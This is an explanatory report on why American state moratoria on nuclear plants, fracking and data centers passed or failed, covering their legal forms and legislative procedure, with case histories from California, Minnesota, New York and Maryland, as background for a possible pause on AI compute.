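# Why past state moratoria on new technologies passed or failed, and what they imply for a pause on AI compute

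## What is a construction moratorium, and how does a state adopt one?

A construction moratorium is a legal pause on approving or building a class of facility, with or without an end date. Since the 1970s, American states have adopted or debated moratoria on nuclear plants, gas wells, livestock farms, mines, wind turbines, cryptocurrency mines and data centers. A legislature can pass a moratorium as a law, a governor can impose one by order, an agency can stop issuing permits, and in about half the states citizens can put one on the ballot.

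Advanced AI is trained and run in data centers, which need land-use approval, often environmental permits, and a great deal of electricity. One data center proposed near Massena, New York, would draw 635 megawatts and keep 316 diesel generators on site (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026). A state that withholds permits can therefore delay computing capacity without regulating any AI model, so advocates of a compute pause (a halt or limit on building or using the computing capacity behind advanced AI) have an interest in how earlier moratoria fared.

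### What the word covers

The moratorium that most Americans are likely to meet is a local zoning pause. The Zoning and Land Use Handbook's *Land Use Moratoria* (2016) defines it as a temporary suspension of building and development permits. The suspension gives a local government time to rewrite its rules, and it keeps developers from rushing in applications before stricter rules arrive. A guide that the Town of Harpersfield, New York, publishes gives two other names for it, "stopgap" and "interim" zoning. Such a pause covers one town or county, and it tends to spare projects that are well advanced. North Carolina's statute lets local governments pause any development approval that the law requires, with limits for residential uses, as the UNC School of Government's *Hit the Pause Button* explains. But unless there is an imminent threat to health or safety, the pause cannot touch a project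 that already has a building permit or an approved site plan, according to the UNC School of Government's *Can We Hit the Pause Button on Development Approvals?*

A state moratorium works on a larger scale. It applies across the state, and a town that wants the facility usually cannot waive it.

A stricter permit rule differs from a moratorium because a developer who meets its terms can build, whereas no application can succeed during a moratorium. Florida enacted such a rule for large data centers in 2026, with a dedicated permitting process and a requirement that large customers pay the full cost of their electric service (North Dakota Legislative Council, *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development*, 2026). The distinction is less clear when the terms are very hard to meet. Wisconsin once let regulators approve a nuclear plant only if they found, among other things, that it would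 be economically advantageous to ratepayers compared with the alternatives, according to a Wisconsin Legislature memo. Although this was formally a permit standard, the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) counts it as a moratorium that kept new reactors out for more than three decades.

Unlike a moratorium, a ban has neither an end date nor a condition that would lift it. Officials often use the two words interchangeably, and the Department of Energy lists Minnesota's flat prohibition on new reactors among the moratoria. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101* argues that most of the nuclear laws were temporary safeguards, not permanent bans. The institute is the industry's trade association and has an interest in that reading, but it is right about how most of the laws work. Still, a condition that nobody meets for forty years may differ little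 from a ban in practice.

### The legal forms

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes advanced reactors, sorts the nuclear laws into four forms: an outright halt, a required legislative vote, a required referendum, and a halt until a permanent federal repository for nuclear waste exists. Most of the 2026 data center bills use a fifth form, a pause with a sunset date, when the law lapses unless the legislature renews it.

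| Form | What lets building resume | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause with a sunset date | The date arrives | Maine's data center bill, which would have run until November 2027 |
| Conditional moratorium | A stated event happens | Nuclear laws that wait for a federal waste repository |
| Required vote of the legislature | Lawmakers approve new construction | Rhode Island and Vermont, for nuclear plants |
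| Required vote of the people | Voters approve new construction | Massachusetts, for nuclear plants, alongside other conditions |
| Ban | The legislature repeals the law | Minnesota, for nuclear plants |

In practice, these forms differ in who must act to end or extend the pause. A pause with a sunset date expires unless its supporters win a second vote to extend it. Under every other form in the table, the pause continues unless those who want to build get it lifted. A conditional moratorium can also leave the decision to someone outside the state. For example, a state that waits for a federal waste repository depends on the federal government, because no state legislature can open one.

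Some bills combine a condition with a date. A Virginia bill's moratorium on data centers would have lasted until utilities had met every outstanding request for a grid connection or until July 2028. A Minnesota bill's moratorium would have lasted until regulators submitted a report, and at least until July 2027.

### From bill to law

Suppose a state representative introduces a bill to stop her state from permitting new waste incinerators for two years. The legislature's leaders send it to a committee. If the chair never schedules a hearing, or the members vote it down, the bill dies there, often without any public record of who opposed it.

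If the committee approves the bill, the full chamber votes on it, and then the second chamber repeats the same steps. The bill can fail on either floor or in the second committee. It can also fail if the two chambers pass different texts and run out of time to agree on one. Bills that pass are usually weakened first. For example, New York's legislators began with a three-year pause on data centers and cut it to one year before passing it in June 2026.

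Most bills never get past this stage. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 191,600 bills in the 2025–2026 sessions, of which fewer than 19,000, or 9.7 percent, reached a governor. (About a fifth of the states were still in session at the time, so the final share will be a little higher.)

After a bill passes, it must still be presented to the governor, and a legislature can delay that step. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, reported on December 2 that New York's bill had not yet reached the governor, six months after both chambers approved it.

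What happens next depends on the state and on the calendar. Say the incinerator bill is in Minnesota, whose rules Michael (2018), in *Veto Procedures*, lays out for the state's House of Representatives. While the legislature is in session, the governor has three days, not counting Sundays, and three choices:

- sign the bill, which makes it law;
- veto it by returning it with a statement of objections;
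- do nothing, in which case it becomes law without a signature.

If Minnesota's legislature passes a bill in the last three days of its session, the governor has 14 days after the final adjournment to sign it, or it fails. This is called a pocket veto, and the legislature cannot override it because it has adjourned. At least 11 governors have a pocket veto, according to EdNC, a North Carolina news outlet. North Carolina's governor does not, and a bill left unsigned there becomes law. Where the governor has a pocket veto, the sponsor of a contested moratorium has a strong reason to pass it before the final days of the session, and opponents may be able to expose it to a pocket veto just by delaying it.

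A legislature can try to override an ordinary veto. By MultiState's count, this takes a two-thirds vote of each chamber in Minnesota and 36 other states, three-fifths in seven states, and a simple majority in six. Only nine states overrode any vetoes in the 2025–2026 sessions. Wisconsin's legislature has not overridden a veto since 1985, which led a Wisconsin Legislature paper to call the governor's power "practically invincible".

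Governors veto only 4.4 percent of the bills that reach them. That average is probably a poor guide to moratoria, because many of those bills are routine and nobody opposes them. When a bill would stop an industry from building, the governor tends to hear from both supporters and opponents.

### Routes around the legislature

A governor can act alone by executive order, but only with powers the executive branch already holds. Usually that means telling an agency to stop issuing a permit. On July 14, 2026, for example, while the legislature's bill remained unsigned, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing discretionary permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more. *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that the order does not affect applications the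 agency had already accepted as complete, or local permits. A project that needs no discretionary state permit can therefore go ahead.

The order is also a conditional moratorium. Foley & Lardner point out that it has no fixed deadline and runs until a state department finishes an environmental study, which Hochul expects to take about a year. CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* and the North Dakota Legislative Council both describe it as a one-year pause, which makes it sound more definite than it is.

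An agency can sometimes freeze permits without an order from the governor, by declining to decide on applications until it has finished a study or written new rules. Agency freezes and governors' orders are both fast but fragile. The governor's lawyers may find no existing legal authority for an order. A court may later rule that the governor or the agency exceeded their authority. A new governor can also generally cancel an order without the legislature, whereas repealing a statute would require another vote in both chambers.

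The remaining route is the ballot. Ballotpedia's *How many states permit initiatives?* counts 26 states with a statewide initiative process, a referendum process or both. In 24 of them, citizens can propose statutes or constitutional amendments, according to New America's *A Case for Responsibly Expanding Citizen-Led Policymaking in the United States*. Supporters of a moratorium write the text and collect signatures. A direct initiative then goes to the voters, while an indirect one goes to the legislature first, according to Ballotpedia's *What states allow citizens to initiate ballot measures* (2024).

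An initiative can fail because it gets too few signatures, a court blocks it, or voters reject it. No initiative can qualify for the ballot in Mississippi, because the state constitution requires signatures from five congressional districts and the state has had only four since 2001. In states that allow veto referendums, opponents of a moratorium can gather signatures to ask voters to repeal one that the legislature has enacted.

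### Design choices that recur

The sponsor of the incinerator bill will face the same few drafting decisions as almost everyone who has written a moratorium, and each decision wins some votes and loses others.

The size threshold determines who has a reason to oppose a moratorium. In the state data center bills that the Rockefeller Institute of Government tabulated in June 2026, it ranged from 1 megawatt, in Virginia, to 100 megawatts, in Oklahoma and three other states. A low threshold gives smaller businesses a reason to join the opposition. With a high one, the likely opponents are a handful of large developers, but they can still build just under the limit. Laws on data centers often set the threshold to cover hyperscale (very large) facilities, usually defined by a power demand somewhere between 20 and 100 megawatts. States can also use a threshold to loosen an old law. In 2023, Illinois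 began to allow new reactors, but only up to 300 megawatts.

A carve-out is an exemption for a named project, place or size of facility. It can win over an opponent who could otherwise block the moratorium. Maine's legislature passed a data center moratorium in 2026 without an exemption for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, stating that she would have signed it with the exemption included. Such direct evidence that a single clause decided an outcome is rare, though it is the governor's own account and she had little to lose by giving it. But every other developer can ask for a carve-out too. Exempting projects with complete applications similarly reduces opposition from companies that have already spent money, but it rewards anyone who rushes to file before the law takes effect.

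Many bills attach a study to the moratorium. An undecided legislator can defend a vote to learn more about the industry more easily than a vote against it. The study can also lengthen the pause. New York's bill sets a one-year moratorium, but the Rockefeller Institute of Government reports that the study is due no sooner than 18 months after enactment, and the North Dakota Legislative Council says the state must complete the study before the pause lifts. If both are right, the pause would last at least 18 months.

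A sunset date makes the bill easier to vote for because the legislature commits to less, but it also makes the pause easier for a patient developer to wait out. The bill can still face opposition. Industry representatives in New York objected even to the one-year version, arguing that it could signal to data center companies that the state does not want them.

### Preemption, base rates and reference classes

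A moratorium can also be preempted, which means that federal law displaces a state law, or state law displaces a local rule. If Congress has reserved a subject for the federal government, a court will refuse to enforce a state's law on it. A state legislature can likewise override a town's zoning pause. In 2026, by contrast, South Dakota barred the state from preempting local limits on data centers.

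A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, and a reference class is the set of cases one chooses to count. For example, if 9.7 percent of bills reach a governor and governors veto 4.4 percent of those, as in MultiState's figures, then about 9 in every 100 bills become law, ignoring overrides and bills still pending. A forecaster who knew only that the incinerator proposal was a bill might start from that rate.

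But most bills are nothing like a moratorium. A closer comparison is the data center moratorium bills that the Rockefeller Institute of Government found in 14 states by June 2026. Two of the 14 had passed both chambers, a higher rate than for bills in general, but neither had become law. The sample is tiny, though, and several of the bills were still pending when the institute counted them.

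## Which states stopped new nuclear plants, and why?

The first state construction moratoria were on nuclear plants. Between 1973 and 1996, 16 states restricted building new reactors. Legislatures passed 12 of these laws, and voters passed or ratified the other four.

| Year | State | What the law demands before a new reactor | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | New Jersey | A finding that the waste disposal method is safe | Legislature |
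| 1974 | Rhode Island | Approval by the legislature | Legislature |
| 1975 | Vermont | Approval by both houses | Legislature |
| 1976 | California | Federal approval of waste disposal technology | Legislature |
| About 1977 | Maine | A waste facility ready when the plant needs it, and a statewide vote | Legislature |
| 1978 | Hawaii | A two-thirds vote of each house | Constitutional convention, then voters |
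| 1978 | Montana | Findings on waste, safety and liability, a bond, and a statewide vote | Voters |
| About 1979 | Connecticut | Federal approval of waste disposal technology | Legislature |
| 1980 | Oregon | A licensed waste repository and a statewide vote | Voters |
| 1982 | Massachusetts | An operating waste repository, other findings, and a statewide vote | Voters |
| 1983 | Wisconsin | A waste facility with enough room, and a benefit to ratepayers | Legislature |
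| 1984 | Kentucky | An approved means of waste disposal | Legislature |
| 1986 | New York | Nothing lifts it, but it binds only Long Island's public power authority | Legislature |
| 1987 | Illinois | Federal approval of waste disposal technology, or a statute approving the plant | Legislature |
| 1994 | Minnesota | Nothing lifts it (a ban) | Legislature |
| 1996 | West Virginia | A national waste facility with two years of operation, and other findings | Legislature |

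New Jersey's place at the top is debatable. Its clause is part of a coastal development law, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* instead lists Rhode Island and California among the first states. But Nuclear News' *Gov. Sherrill, PSEG CEO talk N.J. nuclear expansion* explains that the law came to work as a ban because it required an outdated, federally approved disposal method that no developer could supply.

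New York's law is narrower than most lists of state bans suggest. It bars the Long Island Power Authority from building or operating a reactor in its own service area but does not mention private companies (statute reprinted in Brilliant Maps, *9 States Currently Ban All New Nuclear Power Stations In Their State*, 2024).

### Why the counts differ

Published counts range from 8 to 20, and readers can reproduce nearly all of them from the table if they know what each author left out. The U.S. Department of Energy counts the same 16 states.

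*State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (Lovell 2006) cites statutes from 20 states. Lovell, an analyst answering a question from a Wisconsin legislative committee, looked for any policy related to new plants. His four additional states are Florida, Kansas, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania. Florida's law is hardly a restriction, since it guarantees that utilities can recover the cost of a reactor from their customers. Kansas makes it harder for a utility to charge customers for a reactor that turns out to be surplus. Pennsylvania's rule compares nuclear plants with coal. Lovell cites New Hampshire's statutes without describing them.

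The Nuclear Innovation Alliance counts 14 states that have adopted moratoria but does not name them all. It probably leaves out Connecticut and New York, because the Nuclear Energy Institute also counts 14 without them: eight states with moratoria in force in 2026 and six that have repealed theirs. The Institute lists Connecticut and New York separately as states with partial restrictions.

The lower counts cover only laws still in force, so they fall as states repeal:

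- 13 in November 2021, in Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Bans Tumble as Once-Skeptical States Seek Carbon Cuts* (2021), after Wisconsin, Kentucky and Montana had repealed;
- 12 once West Virginia had repealed too, in R Street Institute's *State and Local Permitting Restrictions on Nuclear Power*, from a free-market think tank, and in GAIN's *State Activites in Nuclear Overview* (2025), from a program at Idaho National Laboratory;
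- 10 in April 2026, in DSIRE's *Nuclear Energy Restrictions* (2026), a list from a database of energy policies, which no longer includes Illinois or New Jersey;
- 8 in the Nuclear Energy Institute's list, which also sets aside Connecticut and New York.

In September 2024, the Department of Energy counted nine statewide moratoria. These were the institute's eight plus New Jersey's, which had not yet been repealed.

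Whether a state still restricts new nuclear plants can be a matter of judgment. Since 2025, Connecticut towns have been able to vote to host an advanced reactor. *Where states stand on nuclear* (Hartman, 2026) calls that change a repeal. Hartman works for the Nuclear Energy Institute, whose explainer calls it a partial lifting, and DSIRE still lists Connecticut among the restricted states.

The best starting point for a base rate is 16, because it counts all adoptions, including those that states later reversed. Counting only laws that bind private builders excludes New York and gives 15.

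### California, June 1976

California's legislature enacted three nuclear bills on June 2, 1976, six days before a statewide vote on a much stricter initiative, Proposition 15. Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) gives the fullest account of both. The initiative would have required the legislature to confirm, by a two-thirds vote, that reactor safety systems worked and that operators could store or dispose of the waste safely. Operators would also have had to accept full liability for accidents, which federal law capped at $560 million. If these conditions were not met, California would have stopped new construction after three years and closed its existing reactors by 1987.

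The legislature's bills asked for less:

- Assembly Bill 2820 dealt with reprocessing, the chemical separation of reusable material from spent fuel. It barred new plants that depended on reprocessing until the federal government had approved a technology for it and that technology existed. The section it created also requires enough interim storage for each plant's spent fuel, according to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983).
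- Assembly Bill 2822 barred new plants until the federal government had approved a demonstrated means of disposing of high-level waste.
- Assembly Bill 2821 ordered a study of whether to build reactors underground or behind earth banks.

To lift the moratorium, the state energy commission must first find that the federal government has approved the technology. It then reports the finding to the legislature, and either house has 100 legislative days to reject it by majority vote. If neither does, the commission may start to certify plants.

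A divided legislature would therefore have shut the industry down under Proposition 15, because nobody could have won the required two-thirds vote in each house. Under the bills, a divided legislature lets construction proceed once the commission has made its finding, but the commission can't make that finding until the federal government acts.

The bills also exempted every plant that was running or substantially built by June 1976. The text that Brilliant Maps reprints lists four reactors, Pacific Gas and Electric's (PG&E) two at Diablo Canyon and Southern California Edison's two at San Onofre. The companies were still building them, so the exemption protected the money they had already spent but not their plans for more plants. Christie recalls in *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act*, a Sierra Club article, that PG&E had hoped for ten plants along the coast. The company challenged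 the law up to the Supreme Court, where it lost in 1983.

The best evidence that the initiative, Proposition 15, helped the bills pass is the timing. The bills could win votes both from legislators who feared the initiative and wanted a moderate alternative, and from legislators who wanted no more reactors. The Environmental Law Reporter called the bills a "middle choice" and suggested they might have persuaded undecided voters that the initiative was premature. It also noted that commercial reprocessing was many years away, so the milder bills could halt new plants by themselves. *California's Proposition 15*, Pacific Gas and Electric's analysis of the vote, concluded that voters, who rejected the initiative by two to one, had found it too drastic.

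The threat of a worse law probably explains much of why the bills passed when they did, though this doesn't prove that they would have failed without the initiative. The opponents of nuclear power lost the vote by a wide margin but still got a moratorium, which has now lasted 50 years.

### Why waste became the usual condition

Before California acted, Rhode Island and Vermont had required only that their legislatures approve new plants. Nine of the 12 states that followed California made construction depend on waste disposal. By Lovell's count, 11 states in all had such a condition in 2006.

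Under the federal Atomic Energy Act, states may not regulate the radiation hazards of a reactor. Minnesota tried to set stricter limits than the federal ones on radioactive discharges from the Monticello plant, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that it could not. A state that refused new reactors because they were dangerous would have risked a similar ruling.

But Congress had left the states in charge of electricity rates, and waste affects costs. If there is nowhere to send spent fuel, the plant's owner must pay to store it indefinitely or stop running the reactor. A state could therefore present a waste condition as protection for ratepayers. The California bills left out reactor safety, as the Environmental Law Reporter pointed out in 1976. The Supreme Court later accepted the economic argument.

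Waste was also an easy issue for legislators to vote on. Christie, who writes as an opponent of nuclear power, recalls that the Atomic Energy Commission had promised a disposal solution soon and allowed construction in the meantime. A waste condition held the government to that promise. Someone with no objection to reactors could support the condition and, in 1976, reasonably expect it to lapse within a decade or two.

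It has not lapsed, because the United States still has no permanent repository for nuclear waste. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, Congress passed a waste law in 1982 and amended it in 1987 to single out Yucca Mountain, Nevada, for study. The federal government designated the site in 2002, but Congress withdrew the funding in 2011 after sustained opposition from Nevada.

Legislators seem to have borrowed from one another. Connecticut and Illinois both require federal approval of a "demonstrable technology or means" of disposal, and their definitions of high-level waste match word for word. Montana took its text from Proposition 15, which Californians had rejected two years before Montanans voted for the Montana measure. Its condition that there be "no reasonable chance" of waste escaping into the environment and its rule against capping compensation for accidents both closely follow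 the California proposition.

The wording of each state's law determines what the federal government would have to do before building could resume. California, Connecticut and Illinois require only an approved disposal technology, a condition a federal agency could in principle satisfy before any waste is buried. Oregon requires a federally licensed repository. Maine requires a facility that is operating or will be by the time the new plant needs it, and Massachusetts requires one that is already operating. Wisconsin required a facility with room for the waste of every plant in the state, but it was the only state in Lovell's survey that allowed the facility to be in another country. West Virginia had the strictest requirement, a national facility that had operated for at least 24 months.

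Sources disagree about what Kentucky's law required. Lovell groups it with the states that asked only for an approved technology. But Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*, a reprint of a 2009 release by an anti-nuclear group, quotes the law as requiring a facility to be "in actual operation" when the reactor needed it and disposal costs to be known in advance. If the quotation is right, Kentucky's law belongs in the same group as Maine's.

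So far the differences have had no practical effect, because the federal government has not met even the weakest of these conditions. If Yucca Mountain had received a license, that would have met Oregon's waste condition immediately, but West Virginia would have had to wait until two years after the repository opened.

### Before and after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. People in the industry and the press often trace the moratoria to the accident. The Nuclear Energy Institute calls the loss of public confidence that followed one of the primary catalysts, and Canary Media, a clean energy news outlet, describes the restrictions as a legacy of the accident.

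The dates do not fit that account very well. Seven of the 16 states acted before the accident: New Jersey, Rhode Island, Vermont, California, Maine, Hawaii and Montana. Connecticut acted at about the time it happened, and the other eight acted later, the last in 1996. Seven states adopted restrictions in the six years from 1973 to 1978 and about five did from 1979 to 1984, so these numbers don't show that the accident sped up adoption.

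Oregon's voters rejected a nuclear initiative in 1976 and approved one in 1980. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island may have changed their minds, but Montana's voters made the same switch between 1976 and 1978, before the accident.

Without Three Mile Island, states might have stopped adopting moratoria after 1979. The industry was shrinking by then. Costs were overrunning, utilities were canceling projects, and no American utility ordered a new reactor between 1979 and the late 2000s. Legislatures might have lost interest with so little left to stop, and the accident may have kept the issue alive. The record can't settle this, but it does show that states did not need a disaster before they would act. California's legislature acted before any American reactor had had an accident on that scale, when it had a deadline and a federal promise to point to.

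### What the later adopters gave up

California's 1976 bills interfered with large companies' plans to build nuclear plants. Most of the later state laws did not, because orders for new plants had collapsed.

By the time Wisconsin's legislature acted in 1983, the state's utilities had already dropped their plans for more reactors. But waste was a current concern, because the federal government was considering granite formations in several states, including Wisconsin, for a repository. An applicant had to meet both the waste condition and the ratepayer test, so a working repository alone would not have been enough to allow a plant as expensive as those of the early 1980s.

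Illinois produced 12.2 percent of the nation's nuclear power from 2001 to 2023, more than any other state on the R Street Institute's list. When it adopted its moratorium in 1987, its utilities were finishing the last of their reactors. The law applied only to new plants, and the legislature could still approve one by statute. The utilities therefore had little reason to spend money fighting it.

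Minnesota's ban came out of a bargain over waste storage. In the early 1990s, Northern States Power was running out of room for spent fuel at its Prairie Island plant and wanted to move some of it into steel casks outdoors. In 1993 a state court ruled that the company needed the legislature's permission, which let the plant's opponents demand concessions in exchange. In 1994 the legislature allowed 17 casks. In return, the company had to add wind and biomass power, and the state stopped approving new reactors.

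Each side got what it cared about most. The company kept a working plant open and gave up reactors it had no plans to build. Environmental groups failed to close Prairie Island but won a ban and a market for wind power. The state had also learned from its defeat in 1971. The ban bars the utilities commission from issuing the state certificate of need that any large power plant must have, and it does not regulate radiation.

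Minnesota's ban on new nuclear plants has no waste condition, although the Nuclear Energy Institute describes it as waiting for a federal disposal facility. Opening such a facility would therefore not lift the ban. Carmenaty (2026) reports in *A State-Funded Study Is Looking Bringing Back New Nuclear Power Plants* that the ban was still in force as of July 2026, while the state paid for a study of new nuclear power.

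West Virginia was the last state to stop new nuclear plants, in 1996, and its waste condition was the strictest. It had no reactors and a large coal industry. It is a clear counterexample to the R Street Institute's argument that legislatures are unlikely to restrict a power source that nobody expects to build. When no company is planning to build, a moratorium may do little in the short run, but it also has few opponents.

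### States with reactors that adopted no moratorium

Pennsylvania, the site of the accident, never joined the 16. It does have a rule for new nuclear plants, under which regulators must find either that a comparable coal plant would cost ratepayers more or that no site for one would comply with environmental law. A nuclear plant can therefore qualify on price. The rule protects coal without ruling out nuclear power, in a state that was a major coal producer and still had several reactors under construction.

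Voters in four other states, Arizona, Colorado, Ohio and Washington, rejected restrictions in November 1976. Each state had a reactor running or under construction. Washington's measure would have required a two-thirds vote for new nuclear facilities, according to its title in Ballotpedia's *Nuclear energy ballot measures*. Colorado's was nearly identical to Proposition 15 but exempted existing plants.

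The reasons for these defeats are clearest in California, where both sides left records. In its analysis, PG&E credited a campaign that stressed higher electricity costs, lost jobs and the closing of working plants. Utilities and manufacturers there had $7 million for the campaign, while the initiative's supporters had about $1 million. Fear of closures seems to have been only part of the reason, since Colorado's measure also lost even though it threatened no existing plant.

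While a utility was building the Callaway nuclear plant, Missouri voters barred companies from charging customers for a power station before it produced electricity. The rule did not ban construction, and Callaway opened in 1984. It may have worked more like a moratorium later. In 2009 the plant's owner, AmerenUE, failed to get the rule repealed and abandoned its plan for another reactor, according to a release reprinted by Electricity Forum. The activist quoted in the release credits the rule, but he had an interest in doing so because he had campaigned to keep it.

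Florida moved in the opposite direction. In the mid-1970s, its siting law required a state review of radiological hazards, and in December 1975 the governor and cabinet sent one nuclear project back for that review. Three decades later, the state was guaranteeing cost recovery for new reactors.

States adopted moratoria even when they already had a nuclear industry. Eleven of the 16 adopters had reactors running or under construction when they acted, and the exceptions were Rhode Island, Hawaii, Montana, Kentucky and West Virginia. None of the 11 closed a working reactor through its moratorium. Owners of existing plants could tolerate laws that applied only to new plants, and by the 1980s few of them wanted to build more.

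## Why did a few states stop fracking while most did not?

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, means pumping water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure to crack the rock and free the oil or gas inside. American companies use it to produce 79 percent of the country's natural gas and 65 percent of its crude oil, according to Casto's *Policy Explainer*, an article for the nonprofit Climate XChange.

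Many of the states that stopped new reactors did so after orders for them had collapsed. Fracking, by contrast, was booming when states debated it, yet seven states paused or banned it between 2008 and 2019. None of the seven had a working shale gas industry.

| State | What the state did | What the industry had there |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Froze permits from 2008, banned high-volume fracking by executive decision in 2014 and by statute in 2020 | Leases and permit applications |
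| Vermont | Banned fracking in 2012 | No known gas |
| New Jersey | Paused it for one year in 2012 | No production |
| North Carolina | Legalized it in 2012 but withheld permits, then lifted the pause in 2014 | No production |
| Maryland | Paused permits in 2015, banned fracking in 2017 | Leases, several of them abandoned |
| Washington | Banned fracking in 2019 | No production |
| Oregon | Paused it in 2019, until January 2025 | No fracking |
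| California | Rejected moratorium bills in 2013 and 2014, later moved to a ban by regulation | A large oil industry |
| Colorado | Never adopted a statewide moratorium | A large oil and gas industry |

### New York's freeze

New York's moratorium began with an announcement meant to help drillers. On July 23, 2008, Governor David Paterson signed a bill that extended the state's well-spacing rules to horizontal wells, the kind companies drill into shale. The governor's office press release, *Governor Paterson Signs Bill Updating Oil and Gas Drilling Law* (2008), promised a more efficient permit process and raised the prospect of jobs. It also said Paterson had told the Department of Environmental Conservation to update its environmental review of gas drilling. At the time, the department had three applications for gas wells in the counties above the Marcellus Shale, a rock formation that runs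 from New York to Tennessee.

That instruction held up permits for more than six years. Barclay Damon's *Update on the Status of Marcellus Shale Development in New York* (2011), a law firm's note to clients, explains how:

1. State law requires an environmental review before the department issues a permit.
2. In 1992 the department had written a single review for ordinary oil and gas wells, so a driller whose plans fit it needed no review of its own.
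3. The department decided that the 1992 review did not cover high-volume fracking in the Marcellus Shale and began a supplement.
4. Until the department finished the supplement, it could not issue the permits.

The freeze did not need a majority in the legislature because existing law already barred permits without a review, and the governor's agency was writing that review. The agency published a draft in September 2009, took comments until the end of the year, and issued nothing in 2010.

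The legislature passed a moratorium bill of its own that year, by 48 to 9 in the Senate and 93 to 43 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *Suspends hydraulic fracturing for the extraction of natural gas or oil* (2010). The Business Council, an employers' group, opposed the suspension as unnecessary, arguing that companies had fracked wells safely in New York for more than 60 years. Paterson vetoed the bill in December 2010, objecting that it would also eliminate jobs in kinds of drilling that had not been shown to cause harm.

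Paterson then issued an order limited to high-volume fracking in horizontal wells. New York Governor's Office's *Executive Order No. 41* describes the older, low-volume method as safe and successful. The order changed little in practice. According to ProPublica's *Executive Order Suspending Fracking Brings Little Change*, the department had already stopped issuing the permits and had about 58 applications waiting. Pete Grannis, a former head of the department, called the order "political cover". Paterson had fired him two months earlier, so he was not neutral, but the department's own account of the waiting applications supports his view.

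The vetoed bill would have paused drilling for about five months. The freeze continued until December 2014, under two governors, without requiring a vote in either chamber.

Landowners who wanted to lease their gas could not force New York to finish its environmental review of fracking. A coalition that claimed 70,000 members sued, as did the trustee of a bankrupt gas company, according to Washington Examiner's *Court dismisses challenges to NY fracking review* (2014). A state trial judge dismissed both cases in July 2014 because the environmental review law allowed suits only over environmental injuries and these plaintiffs had lost only money, according to Babst Calland's *New York Court Dismisses Suits Seeking to Compel State's Environmental Impact Statement*.

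By then the department was waiting for the state health commissioner's report. On December 17, 2014, six weeks after winning re-election, Governor Andrew Cuomo announced a ban on high-volume fracking. The health department's review had found too little evidence to establish that fracking was safe, which in effect put the burden of proof on the drillers, though it also pointed to signs of harm. Babst Calland's *New York Formally Bans High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing to Develop Marcellus Shale* reports that the ban became formal on June 29, 2015, after more than 260,000 public comments.

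Environmental groups such as NRDC (*New York State Codifies Fracking Ban in Budget*) wanted a statute because a later governor could have reversed the ban. They got one in April 2020 as part of a budget bill. According to *Hydrofracking Ban Codified in New York*, an article by the law firm Knauf Shaw, the statute covers wells that use 300,000 gallons of water or more. That threshold exempts the state's older, smaller gas wells, much as the nuclear moratoria exempted working reactors. It also met Paterson's objection to the 2010 bill.

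The definition did not cover fracturing rock with something other than water. The 2020 law paused permits for one substitute, gelled propane. In 2024 the legislature voted to bar another, liquid carbon dioxide, after a Texas company that planned to use it began trying to lease land. A father and son with mineral rights are challenging New York's bans in a federal lawsuit they filed in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Fracking Ban Amounts to Government Taking, Suit Says* (2026).

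### Maryland's pause and ban

Maryland also began with a study. Companies applied to frack there in 2010 and later withdrew. In 2011 Governor Martin O'Malley ordered a three-part study of drilling in the Marcellus Shale, and the state issued no permits during the study.

Maryland's final report came out in December 2014, the same month as New York's health review, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It said the risks "can be managed to an acceptable level" with the right practices and enforcement (quoted in Maryland Department of Legislative Services, *Oil and Natural Gas*, 2017). Both states still ended up with a ban, and the years without drilling during the studies mattered more than what the studies found.

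Bills to stop fracking failed in Maryland in 2013 and 2014. The 2015 bill began as an eight-year moratorium, with a panel of experts to review the health research. Legislators shortened the moratorium and dropped the panel. The version they passed also ordered the state to write fracking rules by October 2016. Legislators who wanted drilling could vote for that version because it set a date for permits to start.

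The bill won more support in the Maryland House after the Senate weakened it, passing 103 to 33 compared with 93 to 45 for an earlier version. The Senate vote was 45 to 2. Both votes were well above the three-fifths majority that Maryland requires to override a veto. Governor Larry Hogan, a Republican who had called fracking "an economic gold mine" in his campaign, let the bill become law without his signature.

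Secondary accounts disagree on several details of the 2015 law, which the state's own records settle:

- *When the pause ended.* The enacted text barred permits until October 1, 2017. Mealey's' *Maryland Fracking Moratorium In Effect As Governor Decides Not To Veto Bill* (2015) gives 2018, probably from an earlier draft. The Maryland General Assembly's *Environment* (2015), which prints the deleted passages beside the final ones, shows that April 2023 gave way to April 2018 before legislators settled on October 2017.
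- *When it began.* The bill became law on May 30, 2015, and took effect on October 1.
- *The House vote.* Scanlon (2015), in *Maryland Might Ban Fracking for 2 Years*, reported 102 to 34. The official count is 103 to 33, perhaps because a delegate corrected a vote afterward. An identical Senate bill passed the House three days later by 103 to 36.

Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigned for the pause, said small businesses in western Maryland deserved much of the credit for it. In Inside Climate News' *Free of Fanfare, Maryland Adopts Fracking Moratorium*, he described an "uprising" of owners who called, wrote and rallied in the days before the votes. Some had reason to worry about drilling because of tourism. But the region was not united, and Delegate Wendell Beitzel, who represented part of it, offered five of the eight House amendments that the bill's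 supporters defeated.

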